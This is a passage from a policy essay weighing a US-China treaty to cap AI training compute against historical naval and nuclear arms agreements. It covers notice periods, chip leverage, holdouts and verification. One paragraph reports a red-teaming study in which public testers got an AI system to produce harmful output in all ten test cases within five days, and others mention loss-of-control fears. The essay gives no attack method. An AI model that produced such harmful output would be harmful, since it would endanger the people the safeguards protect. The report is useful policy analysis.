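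The forecast also depends on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and others think it could give the front-runner a decisive lead if models become able to build their successors without human help. China would then be the declining power and would have more reason to want a freeze. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a country falling behind partway through such a race would have a strong incentive to attack the leader. A declining state has the same motive in Fearon's model of preventive war.

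### Permanent second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

Japan's record supports their forecast. In 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, even though the 1930 London treaty had raised its permitted ratio of warship tonnage. A freeze on AI would make China's lower rank just as visible, but an equal ceiling would not.

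The same record gives less support for using threats. Fear of losing an arms race helped persuade Katō Tomosaburō to accept 60 percent in 1921, but he also obtained the freeze on Pacific bases. In 1930 Henry Stimson hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan. Japan signed, and the treaty's opponents then drove its supporters out of influential positions in the navy. Pressure can therefore get a treaty signed but weaken the officials who supported it.

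Computing power is the obvious thing for Washington to restrict. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, China already depends on American chips, which is why buyers smuggle them, but it is also investing heavily in its own. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips for 2026, while Beijing indicated that it would approve purchases only in exceptional circumstances. A threat to restrict chips would therefore worry Chinese companies more than their government. The threat would also have to be conditional, because controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to sign an agreement.

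China may also see the Soviet Union's experience as a warning. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how the superpowers had built up nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is only one conversation, but the Soviet Union's fate makes it an awkward example to offer a lagging power.

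In their 2025 essay on a joint laboratory, Goldstein and Salib proposed giving China much more. A leading American company and a leading Chinese one would merge to form the world's best AI laboratory. Both countries would have its models and roughly equal shares of the computing power to run them. China would no longer be second, but the United States would have to give up its whole lead, which its government says it wants to keep.

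### What a cap would leave free

A cap on training would not limit how many copies of a model a country runs, just as SALT I limited missiles but not the number of warheads on each. If the United States and China had equally good models but the United States had seven times the computing power, it could run seven copies for every Chinese one. This advantage would make a cap easier for Washington to accept, but it would also give China good reason to ask for a limit on chips.

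The United States gave up little by limiting its ships and missile defences, because Congress was reluctant to pay for them. This mostly does not apply to frontier AI, because private investors fund it. However, Rhodium Group notes that the Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections amid a growing backlash against new data centres. If local opposition stopped companies from building them, the United States would give up less by accepting a cap.

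### Developers outside the treaty

The 1963 test ban survived even though France and China tested in the atmosphere in the years that followed. They were catching up with the superpowers, which had already run hundreds of tests and could still test underground. A state that ignored a compute cap might instead overtake the states that obeyed it.

An open-weight developer outside the treaty would also let anyone download its models, and no later agreement could recall the copies. France, which stayed outside the test ban, could keep its test results to itself. A single holdout could therefore do more harm to an AI treaty than France did to the test ban.

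But holdouts would be easier to stop than France was, because they would need advanced chips from a few suppliers. GZERO Media reports that China is ahead in open-source models. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore cover many of the most important open-weight developers, and Beijing could forbid Chinese developers to publish their strongest models.

mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down on its own, since no other country can produce a frontier model. With a seven-month lead, it would end up five months behind if it paused for a year while China kept its present pace. According to Rhodium Group, supporters of stricter chip controls conclude that the United States can afford to slow down only if China slows too.

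### A replacement for larger training runs

Stockpile stewardship helped win over the American weapons laboratories by giving them money, a purpose and another way to learn about warheads. AI companies under a cap could still do safety research, test models and find more uses for the ones they have. Finke expects the use of models at least as powerful as today's to remain unrestricted, so companies would still have products to sell.

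The two countries could share some of this work. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the next advances in testing and safety may well come from China, whose researchers have been inventive with far less computing power. It adds that China already requires companies to register and test their models, and that this has not dramatically slowed innovation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that such cooperation also carries risks, which governments should weigh.

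However, stewardship maintains weapons that already work. The United States needed few new warheads after the Cold War, so its laboratories could accept a halt in testing in return for a steady budget. A cap would stop AI companies from building their next large models. Much of what investors hope to earn depends on those models, and nobody knows how much money would make up for the loss.

Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about whole countries. A state that builds fewer weapons can spend the money on housing or health care, but a state that gives up better AI also gives up the science, medicine and wealth that AI might have produced, so they call AI disarmament "a nonstarter". A cap that left existing models in use would sacrifice fewer of these benefits than disarmament, but the lost benefits could still be worth more than the money saved on training.

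Some of the research that companies would do instead under a cap on computation could also defeat the cap's purpose. Better warhead simulations reduced the need for test explosions, but research into using computation more efficiently would let companies build the models the cap was meant to prevent without exceeding it. A treaty would therefore have to forbid some of the research that companies would most like to turn to.

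No one can yet vouch for an AI model as the laboratory directors vouch for warheads. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output in ten test cases. They often succeeded in individual cases, but none succeeded in all ten. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. The laboratories can also compare an ageing warhead with records of past explosions, but there are no such records for a model more capable than any yet built.

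### Months instead of years

A navy that obeyed the Washington treaty until it ended gave about five years' warning of a new battleship. Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt data centre would take 12 months to build, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four months. He recommends that a state leaving an AI treaty give four months' notice.

The table shows how much warning the other parties would have if the departing state began building only after its notice period ended, assuming a large training run takes four months.

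| | Notice | Building | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship under the 1922 treaty | 24 months | 36 months | – | 60 months |
| New data centre, fastest plan | 4 months | 12 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| New data centre, fastest completed | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| Existing data centre | 4 months | none | 4 months | 8 months |

The last row matters most for the United States and China, which would presumably keep their data centres to run existing models.

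Finke considers a different danger, that a state outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. If construction takes four months and a member gives notice on the day it starts, the member can begin a larger run just as the outsider begins its first. If the member detects the construction a month late, its response will be a month late. A shorter notice period would solve this but give members less warning of one another's plans.

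If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because he considers the Washington treaty relatively successful. The treaty is a weak precedent for that, because any party could end it from 1936, and Japan did.

Finke would have the agreement end after five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it lapse. Finke recognises that developers could prepare for the end of a fixed term. Japan did this with the guns of its *Mogami*-class cruisers.

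Technology might provide more protection than notice does. Finke mentions proposals for states to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' development. He expects that without such a system, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Fear of the technology itself

If the leader fears only its rival, any relative strength it keeps through a treaty is a loss to the follower. But both sides can gain from a limit if the leader also fears losing control of its own AI. It might then accept an equal ceiling, even though it would lose its lead. It would also have a reason to share safety methods with the follower, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too.

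The two sides can agree to a freeze even if one is more afraid than the other. Suppose a freeze gives the leader 5 points of relative strength and takes 5 from the follower. Suppose also that the leader values the reduction in danger at 10 points and the follower values it at 1. The leader gains 15 points overall and the follower loses 4, so both would be better off if the leader gave the follower compensation worth between 4 and 15 points. But if the leader admits how afraid it is, the follower will probably ask for more.

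Shared fear also makes cheating less tempting, since a state that secretly trained a system it couldn't control would endanger itself. This works only if the state believes the danger is real. A government confident that it could control the system would see a large advantage in building it while its rivals held back.

President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke argues that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have refused, and assumes that governments negotiating over AI would be about as worried. His evidence is a statement on AI risk signed by leading AI figures from both countries, but the signatories would not be deciding on a treaty.

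Goldstein and Salib compare advanced AI to an alien invader. They recall that in 1985 Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether their countries could set aside their differences if aliens invaded, and Gorbachev said they could. But in the same year Reagan's government refused to join Gorbachev's pause in nuclear testing, so agreeing about a hypothetical invasion did little to settle how the two countries should handle nuclear weapons.

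The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that AI control needs more time, not more chips, energy or capital, and that the United States and China can help create that time. Beijing would still have to judge whether Washington wanted the time for safety or to stay ahead, and the terms of an American offer would be good evidence. A government that mainly wanted to keep its lead would propose a freeze or restrict only its rival's chips, while one that feared the technology would accept the same ceiling for its own companies as for its rival's and let foreign inspectors check them.
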